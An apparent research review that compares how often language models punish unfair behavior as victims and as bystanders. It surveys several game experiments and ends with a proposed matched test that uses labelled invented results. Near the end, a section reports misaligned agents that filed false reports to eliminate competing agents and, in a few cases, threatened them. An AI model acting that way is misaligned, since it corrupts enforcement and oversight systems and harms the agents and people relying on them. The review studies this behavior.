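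Li and Shirado tested only two of the four combinations of role and offence, so GPT-4o's results fit two opposite explanations equally well.

| Situation | GPT-4o's measured rate | Rate if only the offence matters | Rate if only the role matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of a partner who fails to give | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Victim of a thief | Not tested | 98% | 13% |
| Bystander when someone fails to give | Not tested | 13% | 98% |
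| Bystander to a theft | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Another experiment comes close to filling the third row. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o watch a trust game. One player, the Helper, has $10 and can send some of it to a Recipient. The experimenters triple whatever he sends, and the Recipient decides how much to return. Cross and colleagues programmed the Helper to send nothing. GPT-4o, as the bystander, could then pay $2 to take $6 from the Helper. In the simplest version, it paid every time.

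The Helper took nothing from anyone and merely failed to give. GPT-4o, as a bystander, will therefore punish a failure to give, even when the fine ($6) is too small to cancel the benefit of keeping the money ($10). This counts against the second-to-last column of the table and suggests that the role itself matters for GPT-4o. The evidence is indirect because the prompts differed in many other ways. For example, the bystander in the trust game learned that a later partner would be told whether it had punished, which gave it a reason to punish that Li and Shirado's victim did not have.

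The offence can't be the only influence on the other models either, because all ten read the same two prompts but their gaps ranged from 0 to −85. The models may have reacted differently to the same features of the prompts, or some may have been so punitive that nothing in the prompts made a difference.

### How people compare

GPT-4o's gap is far outside the range found in the human experiments. But none of those experiments used Li and Shirado's payoffs or compared a theft with a failure to give.

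Li and Shirado adapted their games from a 2014 study of human cooperation by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand, changing the rules to suit language models. They did not run their versions on people, so these two prompts have no human baseline, although one would be cheap to collect. If people also punished the thief much more often than the partner, most of the models' reversed gap would come from the payoffs. If people punished both at about the same rate, GPT-4o's results would be much more striking.

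*Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* suggests that people who punish in one kind of game tend to punish in others, and that this tendency is separate from the tendency to cooperate. Someone who nearly always punished as a bystander but hardly ever as a victim would therefore be unusual. This pattern concerns differences between people, however, so one game could still provoke more punishment from everyone.

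The models show a similar pattern, except for GPT-4o, which is severe in one role and lenient in the other. Across all ten models, the correlation between punishing as a victim and punishing as a bystander is about 0.56, and without GPT-4o it is about 0.83. For instance, o1 was the most lenient victim and tied with Qwen as the most lenient bystander. Ten models from five families are too few to establish much.

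Among people in Zurich, cooperators punished more harshly, but cooperation is a poor predictor of punishment among the models. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas but punished an uncooperative partner 13 times, while DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated and punished 79 times. The victim's prompt tells every model that it gave away 50 points, and it may be odd to ask a model to punish a partner over a gift that the model would hardly ever have made.

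A matched test would use the same prompt for both roles and change only who loses the points. B would take 30 points from either the model or C, only the model could punish, and the fee and the fine would stay the same. Researchers could run it in an afternoon, once with equal starting endowments and once with equal wealth at the moment of punishing. They could also shuffle the order of the options, since Li and Shirado always listed punishment first and acknowledge that models sometimes favor an option because of its position. This bias can't explain GPT-4o's 13% punishment rate as a victim, but it might have raised the rates of models that punished almost every time.

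### Bystanders that punish almost any unequal split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on models as bystanders. Liu, Dai and colleagues adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's bystander game and gave it to 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They created 1,017 agents per model, or 4,068 in all. Each agent's prompt contained a *persona*, a description of one of the human participants that included age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. Because all the agents come from four models, the sample is less varied than one would expect from its size.

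In each of 60 rounds, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them proposed how to divide them. The split was either equal or one of five unequal ones, from 16–14 to 20–10. The bystander had 10 points and could pay a fee, which varied from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the proposer's payoff to zero. The other player kept his share.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the fee rose. The models were much more punitive. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was higher still. If people punished in half of a set of rounds, for example, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing in 92% of them.

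The models' punishment also followed a different pattern. It jumped as soon as the split became unequal and then stayed about the same as the inequality grew, so the models punished a 16–14 split about as much as a 20–10 split. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as nearly all-or-none.

Punishing in this game never makes the two players more equal. A proposer who keeps 16 points is 2 points ahead of the other player before the punishment and 14 behind after it. When the split is 20 to 10, the gap is 10 points both before and after. A bystander who dislikes inequality between the players therefore has no reason to punish, so the models were penalizing proposals for being unequal, regardless of how small the inequality was.

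The models were also less sensitive than people to the fee. GPT-3.5 even punished more as the fee rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to it more than the other two models, but still less than people. Liu and colleagues suggest that models apply a learned rule rigidly because they have no real stakes. But people punished less as the fee rose even though their stakes were small too. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, and someone who never punished in 60 rounds earned 6 yuan from the endowments.

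This insensitivity to price affects any measurement of the gap between victim and bystander. If a model punishes at almost any price, its decision to pay the fee is weak evidence of how strongly it favors punishing the offender in either role.

### Asking models how they feel

Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate their feelings from −100 (most negative) to +100 after seeing each split. After unfair splits, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. For every model except GPT-3.5, the ratings also correlated more strongly with punishment than people's did. The correlation between rating and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.19 for people.

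In a second study, the researchers removed the questions about feelings. The questions roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and for o3-mini, and increased them much more for the other three models. To check whether the rating task itself caused the effect on people, the researchers had 66 people answer arithmetic questions on the same grid, which made no significant difference to punishment.

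Liu and colleagues conclude that models translate emotion into action, and that the experiment rules out a link merely inherited from the training text. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. A language model generates each part of its reply based on the text so far. Once it has written that an unfair split makes it feel −80, punishing the proposer is the consistent continuation, because people who report anger in stories, essays and psychology papers tend to do so. The request for a rating also hints that the split is upsetting, even before the model answers. The experiment shows that asking for a rating changes the decision, but something learned entirely from text could produce that effect.

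Researchers also have reason to word comparisons between roles carefully, because a question about feelings might raise punishment by victims more than by bystanders, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues' agents were always bystanders, so their study can't show whether the effect differs by role. Asking both roles the same question and seeing whether the gap in punishment changed would be a modest test of the anger account for models, in which the researcher controls how much emotional content the prompt contains.

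As punishing became more expensive, the effect of emotion on punishment weakened in people but grew stronger in the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Because the newer reasoning models were less rigid than GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues compare the models' development to that of children, who gradually move from categorical judgments to weighing costs and benefits. The analogy is loose, since it rests on four models from two companies.

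### Personas and other bystander tests

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same game with 54 people and with agents run on five models, which were given personas based on Chinese population statistics. DeepSeek-V3 again punished the most, and the fee had little effect on its punishment. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, rarely punished, so not all language models readily punish as bystanders.

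GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were close to people on average, although they punished very unfair splits more often than people did. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 punished far more than people. The two studies used the same game and share some researchers, but their personas and human participants differed, and 54 people is a small comparison group. Such differences can evidently shift a model's punishment from human-like to extreme.

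Cross and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that personas matter. GPT-4o punished the Helper in 100% of runs without a persona, even at a setting that makes its replies more varied. When the researchers added personas and a prompt asking the model to think about what kind of person it was dealing with, GPT-4o punished in 64.8% of runs if a later partner would learn of the decision and in 48.9% if the decision would stay private.

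The persona prompt asks the agent to describe how it weighs trust and fairness against maximizing its own payoff. Without it, nothing in the game suggests that keeping the money is a respectable choice. The drop from 100% may therefore reflect the prompt's mention of a selfish option as much as the variety of the personas. The 16-point difference between public and private decisions resembles the effect of reputation on people, and Cross and colleagues present it as a prediction about human behavior. They take the remaining 48.9% as a sign of an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness, but an agent that follows a familiar script about fairness would also punish in private.

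Li and Shirado's agents had no personas in either role. Adding personas lowered GPT-4o's punishment as a bystander by a third or more. If personas had little effect on the 13% rate for victims, the reversed gap would shrink without any change to the games. These studies can't show whether the model's "real" level of punishment is the one with personas or the one without. For a company that deploys the model as an agent, the relevant level is the one under the company's own prompt.

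Li and Shirado, Liu and colleagues, Zhou, Wang and colleagues, and Cross and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The rates differed widely even between models released within months of each other, and they changed when the same model switched from answering directly to reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how later models would behave in either role.

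## Groups of AI agents that sanction one another

Agents in a simulated population act over many rounds and collect rewards, so an offence can make an agent a victim by reducing its rewards. A language model that answers a single prompt about a theft loses nothing, whichever role the prompt gives it.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) placed agents with arbitrary group labels in about 4,400 small societies. The label alone made agents favor their own group when they had to give all their points away. When they could keep points for themselves, the effect collapsed in every model that had shown it. Telling a model that it is a victim or a bystander may have just as little effect when it must give up something to punish.

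### Learning whom to punish

In an early study of populations, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) built groups of five *reinforcement learners*, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Unlike language models, these agents had no human writing about fairness to imitate.

Each population went through 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, every agent chose a partner using public reputation scores. The chosen agent could not refuse, so popular agents played more often. The partners then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round some agents decided whether to punish a player. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracted 1. Punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. In some populations, agents were paired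 at random instead of choosing partners.

Under *direct punishment*, the researchers' term for second-party punishment, each player decided whether to punish its partner. Under third-party punishment, the computer randomly picked two agents that had not played in the game, and each judged one of the players. A third kind of population had both kinds of punishment.

Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and only 3 from the target, so Dasgupta and Musolesi gave agents a bonus for punishing defectors. With a bonus of 7, an agent still lost 3 points by punishing a defector. No population learned to punish, and cooperation never became established, even where a better reputation could attract partners. With a bonus of 12, an agent gained 2 points, and cooperation spread in every kind of population. All the results below come from this version, in which agents gained by punishing, whereas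 the people in Zurich gave up money to do it. Paying bystanders made human dictators share less, but these agents could not consider a punisher's motives.

### More cooperation, less reward

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The partner (direct) | Lowest | Highest |
| Uninvolved agents (third-party) | Higher | Middle |
| Both | Highest | Lowest |

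Cooperation is the share of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Total reward also includes what agents gain and lose through punishment. When an agent punishes a defector, it gains 2 points and the defector loses 3, so the population loses 1. When it punishes a cooperator, it loses 10 and the cooperator loses 3, so the population loses 13. A hundred punishments reduce total reward by 100 points if they all target defectors, but by 340 if 20 of them target cooperators.

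At first, agents with direct punishment punished more than agents in any other population, often targeting cooperators, and most of them defected. With so many defectors to practise on, they began to learn after about 140 episodes that they benefited only from punishing defectors. Cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Punishment then fell to the lowest level of any population because few defectors were left. The remaining defectors had less reason to cooperate, so cooperation levelled off slightly below that of the other populations, but the agents lost little by punishing one another.

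Uninvolved agents punished more accurately from the start, and cooperation spread sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that these agents then met too few defectors to learn thoroughly that punishing cooperators is a mistake. They continued to punish cooperators, which kept total reward down. Populations with punishment by both victims and bystanders had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

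These results do not measure the victim–bystander gap. The number of defectors available to punish changed during training and differed between populations, which confounds a raw comparison. Such a comparison would show the usual gap early in training, when direct punishers punished most, and a reversed gap at the end, when they punished least. Where agents could punish in both roles, the same neural network made both decisions. It could not treat the roles differently because its input showed only what the two players had done, not whether its own agent was one of them.

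Even the difference in cooperation is not purely an effect of who punished, because agents with third-party punishment could see reputations when they played the prisoner's dilemma and agents with only direct punishment could not. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each kind of population the information that suited it best, which made the contest fair but makes it harder to identify what caused the difference.

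They also report that, where both kinds of punishment were possible, agents more often chose partners that had punished defectors as third parties than partners that had done so directly. This resembles the way human bystanders who punish sometimes make a better impression than victims who punish. But agents choosing a partner saw only total reputation scores, to which both kinds of punishment added the same 2 points, so they had no direct way to prefer one kind of punisher.

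### Reports that benefit the reporter

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied language-model agents that could report one another for breaking stated norms. The agents competed in three simulated environments for up to 15 rounds.

| | Marketing | Chatbot service | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a post advertising a product | Answer the same request as a rival | Take fish from a shared lake |
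| Reward | Votes from 64 simulated users | 1 point for winning the votes of five simulated users | Fish caught |
| Example of a violation | A deceptive claim | A harmful answer | Overfishing |

A report named an agent and gave a reason, and the reporter gave up nothing to file it. Under the simplest rule, any report immediately removed the target, which earned nothing from then on. This is a much heavier sanction than a fine in a laboratory game.

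Half the agents in each population were compliant and half were misaligned, and all ran on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt produced the misaligned agents by *finetuning*, or further training, the model on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither related to the three environments. They finetuned the compliant agents on good advice and secure code, so the extra training alone can't explain differences between the two groups. Another model judged which agents had broken the norms, and a report counted as accurate if it targeted one of them.

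In the fishery, even the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. In marketing and the chatbot service, a much larger share of their reports were false, so the simplest rule removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

Ye and Steinhardt scored how well the removals targeted violators. A score of 1 means they did no better than removing agents at random. They also tested agents that had not been finetuned but were told to win at all costs.

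| Misaligned half of the population | Marketing | Chatbot service | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on bad examples | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Instructed to win at all costs | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |

The scores reflect reports by compliant and misaligned agents together, so they are only an indirect measure of misaligned agents' accuracy.

The finetuned agents' reports make sense given what the agents gained from each removal. With 16 marketing agents, the 64 votes average 4 each, and removing one agent raises that to about 4.3 for each of the others. The gain is the same whether or not the removed agent had lied, so a selfish marketer can report any rival. In the fishery, the lake can regrow by at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish a round saves the others nine times as many fish as removing one that takes 11, so a selfish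 fisher does best by reporting the worst offender.

An agent can thus gain from stopping the violation or from getting rid of a competitor. Either motive can prompt a report, but only the first gives a selfish agent a reason to report accurately. A reader of an accurate report from the fishery can't tell whether the reporter cared about the norm or about its own future catches.

Stakes don't explain everything, though. Removing even a restrained fisher leaves more fish for the rest, and reports are free, so a purely selfish agent ought to report everyone. The agents instructed to win came close to doing this, and within three rounds most of the agents were gone. The finetuned agents faced the same payoffs but filed false reports in the fishery far less often.

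Accurate reporting was also easier in the fishery, where every agent saw what all the others had caught. A marketing agent saw only the most popular posts, and a chatbot agent saw only its opponent's answer. Poor visibility may have caused some false reports, but it can't explain why misaligned agents filed more of them than compliant agents in the same environment.

The choice of model may matter as much as the stake. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in a team with a cheating peer. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while other models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference (31% against 29%). Ye and Steinhardt found that agents based on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in marketing and the chatbot service after similar finetuning,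 but two models are a small sample.

### Discounting unreliable reporters

Ye and Steinhardt also looked for rules that would make reports useful even when some reporters are self-serving. Their most consistent rule gives each agent a reliability score, which starts at 2/3. After v accurate reports and f false ones, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how heavily false reports count. If k is 3, an agent with one accurate and one false report has a score of 3/7, or 0.43. With four of each, its score is 6/37, or 0.16, so an agent can't protect its influence by mixing honest reports with false ones. Reports against an agent add up, weighted by the reporters' scores, until the total is high enough for a small language model to check the agent's behavior. The agent is out only if the check confirms a violation.

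For finetuned agents, this rule raised the score for picking out violators from 1.33 to 2.76 in marketing, from 1.10 to 2.39 in the chatbot service and from 3.14 to 4.47 in the fishery. It was the best or second-best of five rules in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent. The rule rewards accuracy regardless of whether a reporter has a stake, so a self-interested fisher who reports only actual overfishing keeps full influence.

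### What a marketplace adds

One-shot games show whether an agent will punish an offender whose guilt is certain. In a population of agents, researchers can also see whether agents punish the right target, whether others behave better afterwards, and whether the sanctions reduce payoffs more than cooperation raises them.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested this in a market of 18 traders run on DeepSeek-V3, the model that had punished in at least 90% of one-shot games both as victim and as bystander. The traders bartered goods for 200 rounds and could cheat by taking goods without delivering their own. In one version of the market, any trader could pay 1 unit to take 3 from any other. In another, a trader could pay 1 unit to file a complaint, and if it was valid, the offender paid 5 and the victim received 3.

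| Version of the market | Honest traders' earnings over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Complaints | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that each trader left sanctioning to the others. This is plausible, since the traders were instructed to care only about their own earnings. But free-riding alone should have left them about as well off as traders who could only send messages, and they earned 40% less even in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added programs that always cheated. Either the traders did spend heavily on sanctions, or the possibility of sanctions discouraged trade, or chance played a part, since the researchers ran each version only once.

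The complaint scheme also leaves a victim who files a valid complaint 2 units ahead, while an uninvolved trader who filed one would lose 1 unit. Ng and Shen do not report separately how often victims and uninvolved traders used either scheme.

Agents that write their own rules may avoid punishing one another directly. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs, and none proposed that an agent should pay to punish another. They preferred penalties that the simulation or an overseer would impose.

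### Harmed and unharmed agents

Neither Dasgupta and Musolesi nor Ye and Steinhardt measured how victims and bystanders respond to the same violation when both must give up the same amount to punish it. Ye and Steinhardt's environments have almost no bystanders, because overfishing harms every fisher and a deceptive post takes votes from every rival. There are also almost no bystanders in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which language models played a public goods game and could join a group whose members punished one another.

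The closest comparison comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of activity by 148,000 agents. During that month, automated posts for trading a digital token flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on one day. The study also examined 160 communities that had nothing to do with such trading, and the posts had spread into 47 of them.

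| | Invaded communities | Other communities |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 47 | 113 |
| Discussed the posts | 30 | 60 |
| Complained about them | 21 | 30 |
| Share of those discussing that complained | 70% | 50% |
| Share of all that complained | 45% | 27% |

Harmed communities complained more often than unharmed ones, as human victims do, but many unharmed communities complained too. Among communities that discussed the posts, the difference is borderline, since chance alone would produce one as large about 7% of the time. The difference is clearer among all 160 communities, where that probability is about 3%. However, larger communities may have attracted both more spam and more complaints, and writing a complaint takes an agent almost no effort.

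It is also doubtful that the agents in the other communities were bystanders. In one complaint that Feng and colleagues quote, an agent objects that the posts had filled its own feed, and an agent outside the invaded communities could have the same complaint.

Results from populations of language models can also depend on details that should not matter. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models in games that included a public goods game with punishment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. He concludes that such populations can currently support only exploratory claims. A change of wording can produce a difference much larger than 20 points between harmed and unharmed communities.

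## What a missing or reversed gap would show about impartial enforcement

Under *impartial norm enforcement*, sanctions depend on the violation and not on the enforcer's own stake in it. In a fair comparison, an impartial enforcer will therefore punish an offence as much when it is a bystander as when it is the victim. But a missing gap does not establish impartiality, because several kinds of agent that are not impartial will also have no gap.

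Write s(v, r, o) for the sanction that an agent imposes for a violation of severity v, in role r, on offender o. An impartial enforcer's sanction depends only on v. It is zero when v is zero and rises as v rises. A missing gap shows only that

s(v, victim, o) = s(v, bystander, o)

for the violation and the offender that the experimenter happened to choose. A program that takes 30 points from everyone it meets also satisfies this equation.

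### Missing gaps without impartiality

Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in all 100 runs of both of Li and Shirado's games. It may punish every offender, or it may punish anyone it can. Giving it the option to punish a player who did nothing wrong would show which explanation is right.

A very high punishment rate can also hide a gap between victims and bystanders, and models reach such rates easily. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models deciding for themselves whether to report wrongdoing did so more than 90% of the time on average, but predicted that people would report it only about half the time. A gap could appear if the fee for punishing were higher or if the agent could choose the size of the fine.

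A purely selfish agent has no gap either, because it never pays to punish anyone. If the fee is lowered to zero and an agent still ignores a serious offence, it is not enforcing the norm in either role. The same is not true of minor offences, which people often ignore too. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models anticipate people's reactions to 450 norm violations. They warn that AI systems may over-represent punishment and under-represent the tolerance and restraint that people show.

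A model answering a single prompt has nothing to lose, so the role of victim may be only a label. Equal punishment as victim and as bystander would then not show that the model stays impartial when it has a stake in the outcome. To give it a stake, researchers could have it play many rounds and make its assigned task depend on the points it keeps. They should also check that the points affect its choices, for example by testing whether it punishes less as the fee for punishing rises. If it still punishes equally in both roles as its possible loss grows from trivial to ruinous, the missing gap is much better evidence of impartiality.

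Finally, an agent may repeat a learned rule such as "punish unfairness". Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their models' nearly all-or-none punishment. A program given the split, the fee and the reported emotions predicted the models' decisions with 88% to 99% accuracy and people's decisions with 77%. That looks like rule-following, but a model that punishes nearly every unfair split is easy to predict whatever the reason.

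A model that follows a rule can still be impartial, since judges follow rules too. But it may have learned the rule only for familiar situations like dividing money. A researcher could test this with an offence that laboratory games don't use, such as one agent using computing time that another has reserved. If the model punishes this equally as victim and as bystander, and more heavily when the victim loses more time, its rule is general enough for the punishment to count as enforcement.

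### Explanations of a reversed gap

An agent with a reversed gap gives its own loss less weight than other people's, so it isn't impartial either, though it may look admirably unselfish.

A bystander may punish out of concern for the victim. If the experimenter refunds the victim's loss before the bystander decides, a bystander moved by sympathy has less reason to punish, but one who enforces the norm has as much reason as before, because the offender did the same thing. Sympathy may also depend on who the victim is. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test for this partiality that replaces a stranger in a moral dilemma with a member of "your family" and leaves the physical consequences unchanged. The same substitution would work in a punishment game.

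Training may also discourage a model from acting on its own behalf. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback emphasizes cooperative behavior to suit users. A model trained this way might let an offence against itself pass. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) provides indirect support. Models judged whether an argument had changed the mind of someone who had posted an opinion online, and they were more accommodating when they played that person than when they predicted the person's response as observers.

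*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports results supporting the hypothesis that a model answering as one party to a dilemma shifts blame onto the other party. Changing someone's mind differs from punishing them, but in a punishment game this shift would make victims harsher, which would work against a reversed gap. To test whether training as an assistant causes a reversed gap, researchers could give the same games to versions of a model published before and after that training. If the training is the cause, the earlier version should not have the gap.

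The games may be unequal, as Li and Shirado's were. Keeping the offence the same and swapping only the roles would show whether they are. Even then, the injured player is "you" in the victim's prompt and "Participant C" in the bystander's. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that such wording can affect models' moral judgments. A further version could tell the model to decide for "Participant A" in both roles, so that neither prompt calls the injured player "you".

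### What else impartiality requires

Sanctions have to grow with the offence. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) that punishment should be proportionate to the transgression and severe enough to make it "an ill bargain to the offender". In a game, this means a fine at least as large as the offender's gain. A flat fine will be too harsh for small offences, too lenient for large ones, or both.

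A missing gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment shows impartial enforcement only if people who comply go unpunished. Suppose an agent spends 6 points on punishing offenders and 5 on punishing compliant players, whether it is the victim or a bystander, and each point removes 3 from the punished player. The agent punishes equally in both roles, but a player who complies loses only 3 points less than one who offends. Researchers should therefore report the punishment of offenders minus the punishment of compliant players, alongside the gap between the roles.

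The offender's identity must not matter either, but it often does. Bystanders in Cologne, for example, were far more likely to reprimand women than men for littering. An AI agent might be more lenient towards a copy of itself or a customer of the company that runs it. In Rai and colleagues' view, people adjust to relationships when they enforce norms. A model that predicts human reactions should therefore reproduce this partiality, but a model that decides penalties should not.

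An agent could meet all these requirements without caring about fairness. That matters less to someone choosing an enforcer than to someone studying motives, but it is still a reason to test the agent in situations that differ as much as possible.

### A matched test

A test that changes only who suffers the loss needs three players whether the agent is the victim or a bystander: the agent, a possible thief B, and C, who makes no decisions.

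1. Give B the chance to take 10, 30 or 50 points from one other player. In some runs, B takes nothing, which provides the compliant control.
2. Make the agent the target in half the runs and C in the other half. Set the starting amounts so that all three players have the same totals in both roles when the agent decides.
3. Let the agent spend up to 20 points, each of which removes 3 from B.
4. Describe B as a person in some runs, as a different AI model in others, and as a copy of the agent in the rest.
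5. Repeat everything with ten differently worded prompts, and vary the order of the options.

For a theft of 30 points, the amounts would be as follows.

| | Agent | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is the victim: before the theft | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Agent is the victim: after the theft | 70 | 130 | 70 |
| Agent is the bystander: before the theft | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent is the bystander: after the theft | 70 | 130 | 70 |

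The payoffs are identical when the agent decides, so inequity aversion predicts no gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment. Any gap must come from what happened, not from who has more. The prompts should include the fact that chance set the starting amounts, so that the agent does not treat a low starting amount as a second injustice.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* used the same price and 20-point budget, but its agents could also spend points to reward others. Adding that option here would let the agent spend points on something other than punishment.

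Two roles, four amounts, three descriptions of B and ten wordings make 240 combinations. Running each one 20 times takes 4,800 runs.

The ten prompts have to differ in more than their vocabulary. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' judgments were fairly robust to superficial changes but highly sensitive to point of view. Changing how a judgment was requested reversed verdicts most often. Some prompts should therefore ask for a bare choice and others for an explanation before the choice. Since swapping roles also changes the point of view, some prompts should describe everyone in the third person.

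Researchers should compare the average results for the ten wordings instead of treating the 4,800 runs as independent. A nonsignificant difference doesn't establish that there is no gap, so they should decide beforehand how small a gap would count as none, such as a tenth of the usual sanction. If the agent usually spends 11 points, a plausible range for the gap of −0.4 to 1.0 would meet that standard, but a range of −5 to 6 would be too wide to tell much.

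The table gives invented results for six agents. Each cell shows the average points spent as victim / as bystander.

| Agent | B takes nothing | B takes 10 | B takes 30 | B takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 / 0 | 8 / 4 | 20 / 11 | 20 / 18 |
| V | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 |
| W | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| X | 0 / 0 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 |
| Y | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 18 / 18 |
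| Z | 0 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 11 | 5 / 18 |

V punishes B even for taking nothing, and W never punishes. An experimenter who tested only the theft of 30 would find no gap for V, W, X or Y, and might mistakenly call all four impartial.

X punishes only thieves, but takes 36 points from each of them no matter how much they stole. Someone who steals 10 points ends up 26 worse off, while someone who steals 50 still gains 14. Against X, a thief does best by stealing as much as possible.

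Y's fines are 12, 33 and 54 points, each slightly more than the thief gained. Y is the only one of the six that could be impartial, but it might still favor some offenders over others. Suppose the table shows how Y punishes human thieves, and Y spends only 4 points punishing a copy of itself that steals 30. The copy would keep 18 of the 30 points, even though Y punishes equally as victim and bystander.

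U has the ordinary human gap. It fines a thief 24 points for stealing 10 from it and 60 points for stealing 30. The gap is 4 points for the smallest theft, 9 for the middle one and 2 for the largest. The gap for the largest theft is small only because U has reached the 20-point limit, so a test using only large thefts would make U look nearly impartial.

Z has a reversed gap. As a bystander, Z punishes exactly as Y does, but a thief who steals 30 points from Z loses only 9 and keeps 21.

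### Should the gap be zero?

A thief who had to choose between Y and Z would steal from Z. Li and Shirado warn that unconditional generosity is easy to exploit, as their repeated public goods game shows. In groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time at the start, then less and less. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. The players could not punish one another, so GPT-4o could protect itself only by withdrawing its contributions, which also hurt the other contributors.

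This is a strong argument against a reversed gap, but not for a positive one, because Y deters theft from itself as well as it deters theft from others.

For many AI agents, tolerating a loss would also mean giving away someone else's money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples totaling 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what others would consider appropriate in economic games. Participants rated turning down an offer as no less appropriate when a language model did it on a person's behalf than when the person did it. People evidently don't expect an agent to accept a bad deal just because it is a machine.

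The case for a positive gap rests on *standing*, a person's moral entitlement to call a wrongdoer to account. In *The Moral Ambiguity of Public Prosecution* (2021), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow argues that victims usually have more standing than third parties. A bystander who demands an answer for something that is more properly the victim's business can wrong the victim by taking over her prerogative. In *On Minding Your Own Business* (2011), the philosopher Linda Radzik also rejects the view that everyone may sanction every wrong, and proposes principles for deciding who may.

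Mendlow thinks public prosecution is fairer and more effective than private prosecution, and probably justified overall, but he believes it leaves victims with a legitimate complaint. One remedy he considers is to give them some control over the proceedings, as many civil-law countries do. Another is to punish all offenders much less severely, with no more punishment than a third party has standing to seek. On that view, a victim could be entitled to demand more than a bystander, and Y's equal treatment would be a mistake. But Mendlow allows that if a political community's standing rivals the victim's, his argument may instead show why public prosecution is necessary.

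Standing can also make a victim more lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes a common view that third parties can blame and punish but only the victim can forgive. Govier and Verwoerd defend a qualified version in which people indirectly harmed may also have something to forgive. MacLachlan's *Forgiveness and Moral Solidarity* replies that this is too individualistic, and that some people who stand in solidarity with the victim can also forgive.

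If victims have a special power to forgive, a reversed gap might sometimes be legitimate. But philosophers disagree about whether someone can forgive and still punish, so a forgiving victim may not need to punish less. Many also understand forgiveness as overcoming resentment, which an agent that never resented the offence could not do. Z's leniency might be forgiveness or the habit of an obliging assistant, and we cannot tell which from its spending on punishment alone.

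Locke makes the best case for a gap of zero. He argues that before governments exist, everyone has an equal right to punish, and the offence determines how much. He raises and largely accepts the objection that people are partial to themselves and that "passion and revenge will carry them too far". He considers government the proper remedy, though he adds that an absolute monarch is also a judge in his own case.

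Competing agents filed reports to remove innocent rivals, which supports this worry about partiality. Ye and Steinhardt add that only the misaligned agents explicitly reasoned about using reports to eliminate competitors, and that a few tried to threaten their competitors.

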